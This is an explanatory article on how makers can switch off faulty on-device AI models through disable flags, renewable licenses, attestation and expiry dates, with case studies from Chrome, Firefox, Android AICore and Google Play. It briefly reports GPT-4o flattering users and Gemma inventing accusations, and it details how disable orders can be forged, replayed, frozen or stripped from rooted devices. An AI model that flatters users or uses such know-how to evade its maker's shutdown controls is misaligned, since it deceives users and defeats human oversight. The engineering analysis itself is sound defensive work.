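# Remote disable flags, license checks and expiry dates for on-device AI features

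## Why a faulty model on a device is hard to switch off

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own phone, laptop or appliance, using weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stored on that device. Phone makers, browser makers and app developers use such models to summarise messages, transcribe calls, translate text and flag scams. The user's data stays on the device, and the feature works without a connection. A faulty model also keeps running without a connection, and the maker who finds the fault no longer holds the faulty copy. Makers can sometimes shut a feature off remotely. Li's *Google confirms ‘Take a Message’ microphone bug, disabling on old Pixel phones* reports that Google disabled Take a Message, a call-answering feature that had let some callers hear the room around older Pixel phones.

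### A model on a server and a model on a phone

A cloud model is much easier to switch off than one on a device. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early usage for two days, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) late on Sunday 27 April, and began a full return to the previous version on Monday. The return took about 24 hours because OpenAI paced it to keep the service stable. Users didn't have to install anything. The faulty model was live for about five days, and OpenAI spent most of that time noticing the fault and deciding what to do.

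Cloud providers can commonly restrict or shut off access to their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the cloud off-switch as documented procedures for throttling access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and, at the extreme, terminating the platform. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer some of these procedures. But the paper bases its ratings on evidence from commercial providers, and it treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage, where controls that depend on a provider's platform are less effective.

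A faulty on-device model is hard to switch off because the whole pipeline runs on the phone. With a cloud model, the phone only collects the input, sends a request and displays the result, so stopping the server disables the feature. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for mobile AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the weights of an on-device model as "outside the developer-controlled boundary".

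A model can run on its developer's servers and on other people's devices at the same time. In autumn 2025, Gemma, a Google model whose weights developers can download, invented accusations of sexual assault against US senator Marsha Blackburn. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web workbench for developers, and explained that it had built the model for developers and researchers, not for factual questions (Fortune, 2025). *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by the senator's office, quotes her reply that developers had already exported the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. The letter is a polemic, and its figure of more than 200 million downloaders is her own, but she is right that removing Gemma from AI Studio did not affect copies already on other people's disks.

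Gemma is an extreme case because developers could download the weights and run them in any software they chose. A maker that also supplies the software around the weights can build a disable switch into that software.

### One request through a phone

An Android messaging app that uses Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones, to summarise a long conversation does not contain the model. It passes the text to AICore, an operating-system service that many apps share. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes the steps that follow, none of which involves a server. AICore runs input safety checks on the text and selects the configuration for the feature, which may include a LoRA block, a small set of extra weights that adapts the general model to one task. The runtime, which is software on the device, then loads the weights and runs the model. Huang and colleagues explain that runtimes of this type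 set aside memory for inputs and intermediate results and assign each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or an AI accelerator. The summary goes through output safety checks before it reaches the app.

Apps that use Gemini Nano through the AICore service share one copy of the model, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. A developer who discovers a fault can remove the affected feature, such as a summary button, from their own app, but other apps on the phone will continue to use the same weights. Stopping them all requires control of AICore, which the developer does not have. Google's terms nonetheless make developers solely responsible for the safety of their app's user experience.

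AICore already rejects some requests, for instance when the app is not in the foreground or has sent too many requests in a short time. A maker who wanted it to refuse requests for a faulty model could add another condition to these checks. But AICore has no direct internet access, so it cannot receive a shut-off order straight from a server. Google routes AICore's downloads through a separate open-source program, Private Compute Services, and the order would have to come through that program or some other part of the system.

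Mozilla's *Architecture* describes a different arrangement in Firefox. For some runtimes, the browser downloads the runtime from one place and the weights from another, a model hub that Mozilla or the company Hugging Face operates, and caches both locally. Mozilla gives the runtime its own process, partly so that Android can kill an AI task that uses too much memory without killing the whole browser. Blocking either download would prevent new installations but would do little by itself about a device that already holds both files.

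### What counts as faulty

In this section, a faulty model is one that its maker would rather have off than on. The simplest case is a model that crashes or uses so much memory that the operating system shuts it down. Users notice these failures, and the harm is usually limited to the feature that relies on the model.

Wrong or harmful output is harder to deal with, because the software may be running exactly as its engineers built it. For example, the on-device model behind Apple's notification summaries condensed a news alert into the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Tom's Guide's *Apple scraps Apple Intelligence news feature in wake of false headlines* reports that Apple decided to disable the feature while it looked for a fix. A privacy leak sends data somewhere the user did not intend, and the model's weights may not be involved, since the code that handles the microphone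 or the call can leak data on its own.

Safety filters can also fail, even when the model's weights have not changed. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes protection in layers: safety training in the base weights, safety data in the LoRA block, and filters that inspect both the prompt and the result. If a filter fails, the maker can repair the filter alone, but may still want the model off until the repair is ready.

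The maker also sees less of what goes wrong. Zhang and Couque explain that AICore stores no record of inputs or outputs once it has handled a request. This protects the user but leaves Google with no log to search when the first complaint comes in. OpenAI had live usage signals in April 2025, whereas the maker of an on-device model depends much more on users reporting what they saw. The resulting delay in discovering a fault is separate from exposure, which is the time a device keeps running a faulty model after the maker has ordered it off. Even a perfect off-switch would not shorten the time it takes to discover the fault.

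### Disabling, updating, rolling back and deleting

Disabling a model stops a feature or model version from running but leaves the weights in place. It requires only a small message or a condition checked on the device, and the maker can easily reverse it. Updating replaces the old version, so it requires a better one, which the maker may not have in the first hours after discovering a fault.

Disabling a feature and updating the operating system can overlap. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* describes how Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in test releases of iOS 18.3 and its sister systems. Apple disabled only a narrow part of the feature, but it did so through an operating-system update, which changes nothing on a phone until it is installed.

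To roll back a model, a device must either still have the earlier version or download it again. Google's *About Android AICore* says that AICore keeps both the old and the new model for up to three days after an update, so that a phone can revert immediately if the new one runs into an error. AICore then deletes the old copy, and rolling back requires downloading gigabytes. Three days is probably enough to catch a model that will not load, but it is little time to discover that a model writes false headlines.

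Deleting a model removes its weights from storage. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome may do this even in the middle of a session. Deletion is often no stronger than disabling, because software that finds the file missing may download it again unless something else on the device prevents it.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system to include taking it out of service or disabling its use. It defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Removing Gemma from AI Studio was closer in effect to a withdrawal, since it closed one channel of supply and left the exported copies running.

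Once the model is off, the user falls back to an older model, a cloud model, a version of the feature without AI, or nothing. For Apple's news summaries, the natural fallback was the full original alert.

### Four ways to stop a model

A maker has four main controls for stopping a model that is already on a device. They differ most in what happens when the device receives nothing from the maker.

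| Control | What it is | Who must act to stop the model | Network needed? | If the device hears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable flag | A setting on a server that tells the device to stop using a feature or model version | The maker changes the setting and the device fetches it | Yes, to receive the order | The model keeps running |
| License check | A test that the device holds a current, signed permission to run the model | The maker refuses the next renewal | At each renewal, not in between | The model stops once the permission and any extra time run out |
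| Attestation | A statement about the device's software that its secure hardware signs and a server judges | The server rejects the statement and withholds what depends on it | Yes, for each judgement | No verdict arrives, and the maker's rule for incomplete checks applies |
| Expiry date | A date that ships with the model, after which the device refuses to run it | Nobody, once the model has shipped | No | The model stops on the date |

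A device that cannot reach the maker's server will keep running a model that is controlled by a disable flag, but will eventually stop running one that needs a license. How soon it stops depends on the lease period and the grace period. The lease period is how long a permission lasts before the device must renew it with the server. The grace period is extra time that the maker may allow if the device cannot reach the server when renewal is due. A phone that renews a 30-day lease an hour before the maker orders the model off, and then loses its connection, can run the faulty model for almost 30 more days, plus any grace period.

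Attestation gives the server evidence about whether the software meant to enforce the other controls is still intact. It does not stop a model by itself, so a maker would normally tie it to something the device needs, such as a license renewal. The maker chooses an expiry date before anyone knows whether the model will have a fault, so a device out of contact will keep running the model until that date, even if a fault is found the day after shipping.

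Every control that involves a server also needs a rule for when the device cannot complete the check. The check fails open if the feature keeps running and fails closed if the feature stops. Google advertises that AICore's summaries and smart replies work in Airplane mode. If the service also had to ask a server for a disable flag before each summary, summaries would work on a plane as advertised only if the check failed open. By contrast, if a tablet on a research ship had a translation model whose license expired mid-voyage, and the check failed closed, the tablet would stop translating until it could reach the server again.

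If the translation model was working properly, the crew has suffered a lockout, the loss of a working feature because the device could not complete a check. Because a device with no connection cannot determine whether its model is faulty, failing open risks longer exposure to a faulty model, and failing closed risks more lockouts.

### Three kinds of device

How well these controls work depends on the device. All four work on a connected and unmodified device, meaning one that regularly contacts the maker's servers and runs the operating system as its manufacturer supplied it. With a disable flag, how long such a device keeps running a faulty model depends mostly on how often it fetches the setting.

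An unmodified device would obey a disable flag, but it can't receive one while offline. It may be a phone in a drawer, a laptop on a closed network or an appliance that was never connected to Wi-Fi. A lapsed license or an expiry date can still stop the model because the device checks both locally, provided that its clock is right and the maker has not set the license check to fail open.

On a rooted device, the owner or an intruder has full control of the operating system and can change what it enforces. Samsung's *What is the 'Rooting' on Android devices* lists ordinary motives for rooting, such as removing bundled apps or installing a newer version of Android after official support has ended. It also warns that rooted phones may stop receiving official updates. Google's *Security risks with modified (rooted) Android versions* says that modified versions of Android get no automatic security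 updates from Google. A shut-off delivered in an update may therefore miss these phones even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

A user who wants to keep a model running can root the phone. Whoever controls the operating system can then overwrite the disable flag, turn back the clock or remove the check from the program, even if the phone is online and receives every order. Makers can refuse to support such phones. Android Authority quotes Google's documentation for its summarisation interface, which does not support devices with an unlocked bootloader (the program that starts the operating system, which owners commonly unlock before rooting a phone). But that restriction applies only within Google's own software. Huang and colleagues describe attackers who extract models by reverse-engineering an app or dumping the device's memory, and anyone who has the weights in a usable form can load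 them into another runtime that contains no check.

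## Building a disable flag that the device fetches from a server

Many makers can add a disable flag to the system their apps and browsers already use to download settings. Chrome's system is called Chrome Variations, or Finch. Google's *Understand Chrome Variations* explains that the browser requests a configuration file at each start and every 30 minutes, and that the file can turn features on or off. Google uses the system mostly to introduce changes gradually, and only rarely to switch something off in an emergency. A flag meant to stop a faulty AI model needs more care than a setting for an experiment, because someone may want to forge or block it, and a model already in memory can keep running after the setting changes.

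### From the server to the model

The maker first publishes the setting. Brave, whose browser has a similar variations system, documents how it does this. Its build servers compile the settings into a compact file, sign it with a private key, and put the signature and a serial number in the headers of the server's response.

The device fetches the file at startup and on a timer. Before using the file, the device should check its signature against a public key that shipped with the app, and check that it is newer than the stored copy. If both checks pass, the device replaces the old copy in a single step, so that losing power can't leave a partial file. The stored copy has to survive a restart, because otherwise a user could bring the faulty model back by restarting the phone in airplane mode.

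The runtime should then check the stored copy of the flag before each inference (each time the model computes an answer). The check needs no connection, so a summary feature can still work on a plane. Checking only when the app opens is simpler, but people leave apps and browsers open for weeks. The software that loads the weights, such as AICore, should run the check. If an app only hides its summary button, a home-screen widget or background task may still be able to use the model.

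A disable order can also arrive while the model is running. The runtime should then cancel the answer in progress, unload the weights from memory and reject queued requests. Cancelling matters little for a two-line summary, but it may interrupt a meeting transcription that has been running for an hour.

Finally, the device reports back to the maker. A useful report includes the number of the setting and whether the device has only received the order or has also stopped the model, since days can pass between the two.

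### Choosing what the order covers

Suppose a maker discovers that two versions of its summarisation model produce nonsense on one type of AI accelerator. The order could look like this:

```
{
  "sequence": 418,
  "issued":  "2026-12-07T09:01Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-14T09:01Z",
  "feature": "message-summary",
  "model_versions": ["3.2.0", "3.2.1"],
  "hardware": ["accelerator-b2"],
  "region": "all",
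  "action": "disable"
}
```

A disable order can be too narrow and leave faulty models running, or too broad and turn off working features. If the harm is serious and the cause is still unknown, the maker should probably start with a broad order and publish a narrower one once engineers find the fault.

The feature field is useful when several features share the same weights. If a model writes false summaries but corrects spelling well, the maker can disable only the summaries. If the fault is in the weights, for instance because the model repeats private data from its training, the order should name the model version and apply to every feature that uses it, since a list of features could miss one.

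Listing exact versions lets a repaired version 3.2.2 run as soon as it arrives, without a second order. It also leaves version 3.1 running, which is right only if someone has checked that 3.1 doesn't have the same fault. A hardware field limits the order to the devices with the fault, much as Google disabled Take a Message only on older Pixel phones. Region is less dependable, because a device can infer it from the language setting, the SIM card or the network address, and these may disagree for a traveller.

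A flag can replace a model or limit what its output triggers, instead of shutting the whole feature off. Chromium (2017), the open-source project behind Chrome, lists a flag that makes Chrome on Android use a server model for scam detection in place of the on-device one. A maker could use such a flag to keep the feature running while the local model is off, but the phone would then send a server data that users may have expected to stay on the device. Another flag on the list controls whether Chrome withdraws a website's permission to send notifications after an on-device model has repeatedly marked them as suspicious. If that model started wrongly marking notifications from honest websites, Google could stop the automatic withdrawals and leave the warnings on.

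The maker must also choose whether the device or the server checks if the order applies. In the example above, every device downloads the same file and compares the fields with its own model and hardware. The maker can sign one file for everyone, and the device doesn't have to disclose what it runs. Alternatively, the device can send a description of itself, and the server chooses the response. The maker can then change the criteria without changing the app, but can only use criteria based on what the device reports.

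### Forged, replayed and withheld settings

A scammer would want to forge a disable order, because it could turn off scam detection on the victim's phone, while someone who benefits from a fault in the feature would want to block a genuine order.

A signature prevents an intruder who controls the server, or a cache that delivers the file, from forging a new order unless they also have the private key. HTTPS doesn't protect against this because it only prevents outsiders from altering the file on its way to the device. The signature's protection depends on how the key is handled. Brave instructs staff to keep it in a secure vault that the build servers can access, so an intruder who takes over those servers may be able to sign whatever they like.

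A valid signature does not show that a file is current. Suppose the maker discovers a fault and publishes file number 418, which disables the model. File 417 has no disable order, and its signature is still valid. In a replay attack, someone sends file 417 to a device that has already accepted 418, to turn the model back on. The device prevents this by storing the highest number it has accepted and rejecting any file with a lower one. To turn the model on again, the maker publishes file 419 without the disable order. A newly installed app has no stored number, so each release should ship with a recent one.

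The sequence number doesn't help a device that never received number 418. An attacker can keep delivering number 417, which is as new as anything the device has seen. This is called a freeze attack, and the device cannot tell whether there is no new order or someone is withholding one. Blocking the connection has the same effect and requires little skill. A user can block the maker's settings server on a home router, and an ad blocker might block it by accident.

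The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, guards against freeze attacks by putting an expiry date on the metadata. The publisher re-signs a small timestamp file at short intervals, even when nothing has changed, and each copy is valid only briefly. The client checks that the file's version number hasn't gone down, then that the file hasn't expired. If it has expired, the client abandons the update and can report a possible freeze attack.

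A maker can limit how long an attacker can hide a disable order by giving every setting an expiry date and signing a fresh copy every day. Suppose a phone fetches a setting that the maker issued on Sunday at 9:00 and that is valid for seven days. An attacker then cuts the phone off from the server, and the maker publishes a disable order on Monday at 9:01. The old setting remains valid until the following Sunday at 9:00, so the attacker can hide the order for just under six days without the phone detecting anything. If the setting had been valid for only one day, it would have expired on Monday at 9:00, a minute before the maker published the order.

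Detecting the freeze does not stop the model. The Update Framework can respond to stale metadata by refusing to install anything, which leaves the existing software running. A disable flag is meant to stop that software, so the maker has to choose whether the model keeps running when the setting expires (failing open) or shuts off (failing closed). If it fails closed, the flag becomes a short license, and an outage of the maker's signing service would lock out healthy devices. The expiry check also depends on the device's clock.

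Someone who steals the signing key can sign a setting with an enormous sequence number. Devices that accept it will reject later genuine settings, which have lower numbers, even after the maker replaces the key. In The Update Framework, where this is called a fast-forward attack, clients recover by discarding their stored version numbers when the publisher changes the relevant keys. A publisher can also require several signatures on its most important files and keep the keys for those signatures offline. An offline key is harder to steal but slower to use in an emergency, so the maker needs to plan who can reach it at night.

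### Chrome's kill switch for phishing detection

Google has built a kill switch for the on-device model that Chrome uses to look for signs of phishing in the pages a user visits. According to a comment beside the switch in Chromium's list of features, the model runs on a large fraction of page visits, so crashes do a lot of damage even if only a small share of users have a bad version. The switch lets Google deal with "long-tail component versions", the various older copies that remain on some devices, while engineers fix the cause.

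The same switch also halts distribution of the model, so new installations don't keep downloading a model that Google is trying to remove. But it turns off all on-device phishing detection, so users with a good version lose that protection too. Google accepts this because the browser would otherwise crash as people move around the web.

Engineers routinely delete flags once a feature has launched, and they can remove an emergency switch by mistake. Chromium's developers guard against this with code comments. For example, they marked the flag for a different Safe Browsing feature, which depends on a third party's server, with a note to keep the flag after launch because it serves as a kill switch. Makers of on-device models should do the same, since people may discover a model's faults long after launch.

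Chrome's flags do not reach every device. Some companies have a policy that blocks all Finch settings, according to Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025). If Google ships a feature enabled in Chrome's code and later sends a kill switch, browsers in those companies keep the feature. Administrators can instead accept only settings critical for security or stability, including critical rollbacks. A disable order for a dangerous model would have to be classified as critical to reach companies that choose this option. Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework* recommends against switching the system off because doing so can delay urgent fixes.

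Google's remedy is to ship risky features turned off and use a server setting to turn them on. A browser that never receives settings therefore never runs such a feature. A laptop that receives the setting and then loses its connection can keep the feature on, so Google overstates when it claims this guarantees that it can disable the feature for absolutely all users in an emergency. Once Google is satisfied with a feature, it switches the feature on in the code and lets the server setting lapse, after which only a kill switch can turn the feature off remotely.

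### Removing a model by leaving it out of a reply

Chrome can also delete a model without an explicit order to do so. Chromium (2019) contains the code that manages a group of small models, including the one for phishing. Chrome sends Google's server a list of the models its features have registered to use, along with the version it has of each, the browser's language and the runtime version it supports. For each model it covers, the reply contains either a download address or an entry without a file, which means the stored copy is up to date. If the reply leaves out a requested model, Chrome deletes its stored copy and notifies the feature that was using it.

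This saves the maker from designing a special message, and it removes the weights as well as disabling them. It also fits with distribution, because the same server stops offering a model to new users and triggers its deletion from existing users' browsers. But an entry can also be missing by mistake. Chrome deletes nothing if the request fails, but if the server returns a valid, empty reply, Chrome deletes every model in the request. A mistake in Google's database could therefore remove healthy models from every browser that checked in. A maker copying this design could require an explicit entry for each removal, or have the device reject a reply that would delete everything at once.

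Removal also depends on Chrome's download system. Chrome skips the request if component updates are off, or if its download service is unavailable, because it couldn't fetch a new model anyway. In either case, the browser keeps its faulty models even if it could have contacted the server. Deleting a model's file also doesn't clear any copy in memory. Chrome notifies the feature that the model is gone, but the feature's own code has to release that copy.

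### Firefox's list of allowed and denied addresses

Firefox allows or blocks AI models based on the web address they come from. Mozilla's *Running the pipeline API* describes the list of rules, which Mozilla sends to browsers through its Remote Settings service. Each entry contains the beginning of a web address and the word ALLOW or DENY. An entry can cover one version of a model, all its versions, everything from one organisation or an entire website. tarek proposed the design in *models and organizations allow/deny lists*, and Mozilla shipped it in Firefox 134. Anyone can view the live list in Mozilla's *Firefox AI Runtime*.

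A DENY entry blocks downloads and also stops Firefox from loading a model it has already stored. Before Mozilla's model hub code returns a stored file, it checks the file's address against the list. If the address is denied, Firefox raises an error and the engine doesn't get its weights. Mozilla's documentation suggests that the entry blocks only downloads, because it describes the check as happening when Firefox is about to fetch a file.

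The code then tries to delete the stored model, but this step appears to contain a mistake. Firefox stores each model under a name that includes the website it came from, such as model-hub.mozilla.org, and the deletion request leaves the website out. Firefox would then find no match and leave the file on the disk. The model still can't load through this route, so the mistake wastes space but doesn't bring back the fault. However, Firefox records the deletion in its usage statistics before looking for anything to delete, so Mozilla could count models as deleted when they are still on the disk.

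A new DENY entry does not take effect immediately. Mozilla's engine code reads the list once, when it creates the object that fetches models, and then reuses that object. When the server sends a new entry, the handler for new entries does nothing. If a feature asks for an engine with the same options as one already running, Firefox returns the running engine, with the weights still loaded. Firefox has a function that shuts an engine down and waits up to five seconds for it to close, but a new entry does not trigger it. A user who leaves the browser open can therefore keep using a denied model. Restarting Firefox recreates the objects and rereads the list.

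The list fails closed. Mozilla's address checker tests the DENY entries first, then the ALLOW entries, and refuses any address that matches neither. According to a comment in the engine code, Remote Settings returns an empty list when there is an error. Firefox would then refuse every model from an outside website, including working models it had already stored, and accept only files that ship inside the browser.

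Mozilla's list identifies a model by its address, so Mozilla needs two entries to block the same weights on two websites. An entry ending in "v1" without a closing slash would also block v1.2 and v10. A fingerprint computed from the weights would identify the file wherever it came from, but a maker would then need a separate entry for each version. A user can bypass the list by setting an environment variable that Mozilla provides for developers.

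Mozilla can also replace a faulty model instead of disabling the feature that uses it. Each Firefox feature has a record on the server that names its model and the model's revision. In an example from Mozilla's *Models management*, the feature that describes images in PDF files uses revision v0.5.0 of a model called distilvit. If Mozilla changes the revision in the record, Firefox downloads the new one without a browser update. Mozilla could therefore roll the feature back by changing the record to an older revision that works. On a slow connection this takes longer than a DENY entry, but the user ends up with a working feature.

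### Three crashes and the model is off

A device can also stop a model without contacting the maker, if it can detect the fault. Chieng (2025), in *Summarizer API*, reported such a case from Chrome. Code that used Chrome's built-in summariser stopped working in August. At first Chrome reported the model as available but could not start a session. After a few more attempts, it reported the model as unavailable, with a message that the model process had crashed too many times "for this version". Chrome's diagnostic page showed 3 crashes out of a maximum of 3. A second developer had the same problem.

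This limit works offline and takes effect within minutes, which no server flag can do. It also applies regardless of what caused the crashes. Chieng found that a later build of Chrome fixed the problem, so the fault may well have been in the browser rather than the weights. The message doesn't make clear whether "this version" refers to the model or the browser. If the count resets with every browser update, a model that crashes gets three more chances each time. If it resets only when the model changes, a browser update that fixes the fault would leave a working model switched off.

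A crash limit doesn't detect a false headline, a leaked recording or a weakened safety filter, because the software keeps running in all of these cases. It can replace the disable flag only for the simplest faults. It can also help the device receive the flag, because a browser that has stopped crashing can stay open long enough to download new settings.

### Returning to an older configuration

Chrome has safeguards against bad configurations as well as bad models. A faulty configuration could make the browser crash at every start, before it had time to download a corrected one. Chrome therefore keeps a second configuration that is treated as safe, stored separately from the latest one. After several crashes in a row, the browser starts with the safe configuration, and after more crashes it starts with none. Repeated download failures have the same effect. In the code of Chromium (2017),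 the browser uses the safe configuration after 25 consecutive download failures and no configuration after 50.

This protection can undo a disable order because it deliberately restores an older configuration, as a replay attack does. Suppose Chrome is running configuration A when it downloads configuration B, which disables a model. Chrome then saves A as the safe copy, because it has been running A. B takes effect at the next start, but Chrome saves B as safe only after it completes another download while running B. If the browser crashes repeatedly before that download, or if 25 downloads in a row fail, the next start uses A and the model comes back on.

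Crashes are the more likely cause. The disabled model can no longer cause them, but configuration B also has settings for many other features, and a mistake in any of them could crash the browser. Chrome would then discard the whole file, including the disable order. Failed downloads should be the cause less often. Chrome tries once every half hour, so 25 failures in a row take about twelve and a half hours of running. Chromium's engineers set the threshold high to avoid false alarms. They noted that in January 2018, even at the 99.5th percentile, phone users tended to see fewer than four failures in a row.

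Even after B has become the safe copy, 50 failed downloads can still undo the order, because without a configuration each feature returns to the default in the program's code. A feature that ships switched on and that Google has disabled with a kill switch turns back on, while one that ships switched off and needs a server setting to run stays off. This is another reason for Google's practice of enabling risky features from the server.

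The reversal ends once the browser completes a download, which resets both counts, and restarts with the latest configuration. A laptop with a brief network problem may recover soon, but a computer moved to a closed network could run the faulty model indefinitely. A maker can avoid this by storing disable orders separately from ordinary settings, so that returning to an older configuration doesn't affect them. Only a newer signed order should lift them. The code that reads these orders then has to be very simple, because a mistake there could crash the app at every start, with no safe copy to go back to.

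### The delay on a single device

Even if nothing fails, a device takes time to act on a flag. The delay is the time until the next fetch plus the time until the device applies what it fetched.

Suppose a user opens an app every day at 9:00. The app fetches its settings when it opens but applies them at the next opening, so that nothing changes while the user is working. On Monday at 9:01, just after the app's fetch, the maker publishes a flag to disable a faulty model. On Tuesday at 9:00, the app downloads and stores the flag but still runs the model, because it is using Monday's settings. The app disables the model on Wednesday at 9:00, just under 48 hours after the maker published the flag. If the app fetched and applied the flag before the first inference, it would disable the model on Tuesday at 9:00, just under 24 hours after publication.

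Chrome fetches its configuration every 30 minutes but activates the new settings only when the browser restarts. A laptop whose owner restarts Chrome once a fortnight can therefore have a disable order on its disk within half an hour and keep running the model for almost two weeks. Keeping settings constant while the browser is running helps experiments but not a disable order, which the maker can exempt by having the runtime read it separately before each inference.

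The interval between fetches can also be longer than a developer expects. Firebase Remote Config, Google's service for changing settings in other companies' apps, has a default minimum fetch interval of 12 hours. An app that fetches again sooner gets the copy already on the device. This doesn't affect an app opened once a day, but if a user opens the app every hour and it last fetched at 9:00, a flag published at 9:01 will not arrive until 21:00. Developers can shorten the interval, and they decide separately when the app activates the values it has fetched. A push message can also prompt an online device to fetch immediately, but the device should still check the result's signature and sequence number.

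Fetching before the first inference makes the user wait for the network. The app can limit the wait to, say, two seconds and then use the stored setting. On a plane, the first summary would take up to two seconds longer, and the feature would otherwise work as usual. On a slow connection, the flag might not arrive in time, so the app should let the download finish in the background and apply the flag as soon as it arrives.

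## Requiring a license that must be renewed

A renewable license can stop a device that never receives a disable flag, because the device needs a new message from the maker to keep the model running. Software companies built such licenses to collect payment. A customer who stops paying loses the software within weeks, even if they disconnect the computer. The maker can turn such a license into a safety control by giving the license server a list of withdrawn model versions. The server then refuses to renew the license for any version on the list, whether or not the customer has paid.

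Payment licenses need some changes before a maker can use them to withdraw a faulty model. A payment server mainly has to identify the customer, so the renewal request may leave out the model's version. Free users often have no license, or one that never expires, although a faulty model does as much harm in a free app. If the maker refuses to renew a paying customer's license because it has withdrawn the model, it should offer a replacement or at least an explanation.

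### From issue to refusal

When the user first opens the feature, the runtime sends the license server the model's version, a public key that identifies the device, and a nonce (a random number that it uses only once). If the maker hasn't withdrawn that version, the server signs a token like this one:

```
{
  "nonce":       "52e08c",
  "device_key":  "b91c47",
  "model":       "message-summary",
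  "version":     "3.2.0",
  "issued":      "2026-12-06T09:00Z",
  "renew_by":    "2026-12-13T09:00Z",
  "grace_until": "2026-12-16T09:00Z"
}
```

The runtime verifies the signature as it would for a disable flag. Because the reply repeats the nonce, nobody can answer a new request with a copy of an old approval.

The device key binds the token to one phone. The phone's secure hardware holds the matching private key and never releases it. Before loading the model, the runtime has the hardware sign a random number and checks the signature against the key in the token. A token copied to another phone fails this check. Binding matters more for payment than for safety, since a copied token for version 3.2.0 expires on the same date on every phone, and nobody can get a later one once the maker withdraws that version. Google's *Licensing Reference* advises most developers against restricting an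 app to one device, partly because users may lose access to apps they have licensed.

A device can check a token without a connection. *Offline verification*, from the licensing software company Cryptolens, shows a program that loads a signed file and checks that the file belongs to the machine. The developer can also limit how long a customer may stay offline, for example to 30 days after the last activation. As with a disable flag, the runtime should repeat the date check before each inference.

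License checks take little time. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) found that verifying a signed knowledge pack (a bundle of documents that a local model consults) took about 4.5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and a license is much smaller than a pack. They also tried nine attacks on the device's process for updating packs. Six succeeded when the device checked only signatures and file fingerprints. A fuller check of version, expiry, revocation and compatibility stopped them, and a license needs this fuller check too.

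The device can contact the server before the lease ends. Sendpad, a tool for software developers, validates its license every 24 hours but lets customers work offline for 30 days, according to Sendpad's *Offline grace*. A connected device on this schedule would detect a withdrawal within a day.

A license can also expire after a set amount of use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses for AI chips that unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new license. A phone maker could similarly allow 500 summaries per renewal. This limit wouldn't depend on the phone's clock, but someone who summarises one conversation a day could use a faulty model for more than a year.

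If the maker has withdrawn the version, the server refuses the renewal request. The runtime should then end the lease immediately, even if it has days left, and unload the weights. It also has to save the refusal. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018), an early design for keeping a provider in control of a model on a customer's computer, warns that someone can replace a program's saved state with an older copy, even if the program encrypted it. A user could restore a cancelled token this way, though it would still expire on its original date. Hardware counters that only go up can prevent this.

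The server should sign refusals as well as approvals. Google Play signs only approvals, which is enough for paid apps because customers have no reason to forge a refusal of an app they bought. But a scammer might forge a refusal of a safety license in order to turn off scam detection.

The grace period is only for devices that can't get an answer, so a refusal must never start it.

### A yes-or-no answer and a key

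In the simplest design, the server approves or refuses the license, and the weights are stored unencrypted on the device. Anyone who can change the program can then remove the license check. A stronger design encrypts the weights and sends the decryption key with the approval. A device that has never received the key can't use the weights with any software.

*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype of this design for Arm processors, the kind in most phones. The encrypted model is kept in ordinary storage. A small program runs in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system can't read, and proves to the vendor that the program hasn't been altered. The vendor then sends it a key that works only for that enclave and that version of the model. If the license has expired, the vendor withholds the key, and the enclave can't decrypt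 the stored file. A vendor could also withhold the key for a faulty version without disabling other versions.

In a test with a speech model that recognised ten words, the protection raised the running time from 379 to 387 milliseconds and left accuracy at 75%. The model was only about 49 kilobytes, so the result doesn't show how a language model of several gigabytes would perform.

Once the enclave has decrypted the model, it can answer any number of requests without contacting the vendor. A phone that stays on can therefore keep running a faulty version after the vendor withdraws it, for as long as the model remains in memory. If a phone restarts on a plane, it can't run even a working model until the plane lands, because the enclave needs the key again.

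Storing the key on the device avoids the lockout but can make the license permanent. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) proposes a license token that contains the decryption key, encrypted so that only one device's secure hardware can read it. This stops a customer from copying the model to a second machine, but the token as described has no end date, so the first machine could keep running the model after the maker withdrew it. A maker who wants both offline use and a deadline needs secure hardware that stores the lease dates with the key, stops using the key when the lease ends, and relies on a clock the user can't turn back.

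A key can also cover only part of a model. *SECNEURON* (2025) proposes an encryption scheme in which exchanging a key turns individual tasks of a language model on or off, without the user having to download the model again. For example, social content could be blocked when a device enters child mode. If only one task is faulty, a maker could withhold the key for that task.

On Samsung devices, the key can depend on the version of the app. According to Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model*, a system service checks the app's name, developer key and version code against the rules in a policy file when the app loads an encrypted model. The rules can distinguish an old release from a new one without a server, but the maker would have to change the file to block a release that the rules already allow.

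### Google Play's validity and grace times

Google Play's licensing service lets an Android app check that its user obtained it legitimately. Each approval has a validity time, after which the app must check again. For a paid app, Google first sets this time to cover the refund period, and later typically sets it to several days. The approval also includes a grace time and a retry count for when the app can't get a response, typically at least five days and ten retries.

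An offline phone can use its stored approval until the validity time passes. After that, each check fails with a request to retry, and the grace rules apply. Google's default code blocks the app only when the grace time has passed and the retries have run out. For example, if the app allows ten retries, checks once per launch, and is opened once a week without a connection, the tenth permitted launch comes nine weeks after the first. This leniency is generous to a paying customer, but a safety license should stop working when the grace time passes, even if retries remain. Google also supplies a strict policy that stores no approvals and allows no retries, so an app that uses it stops working whenever the phone is offline, such as on a flight.

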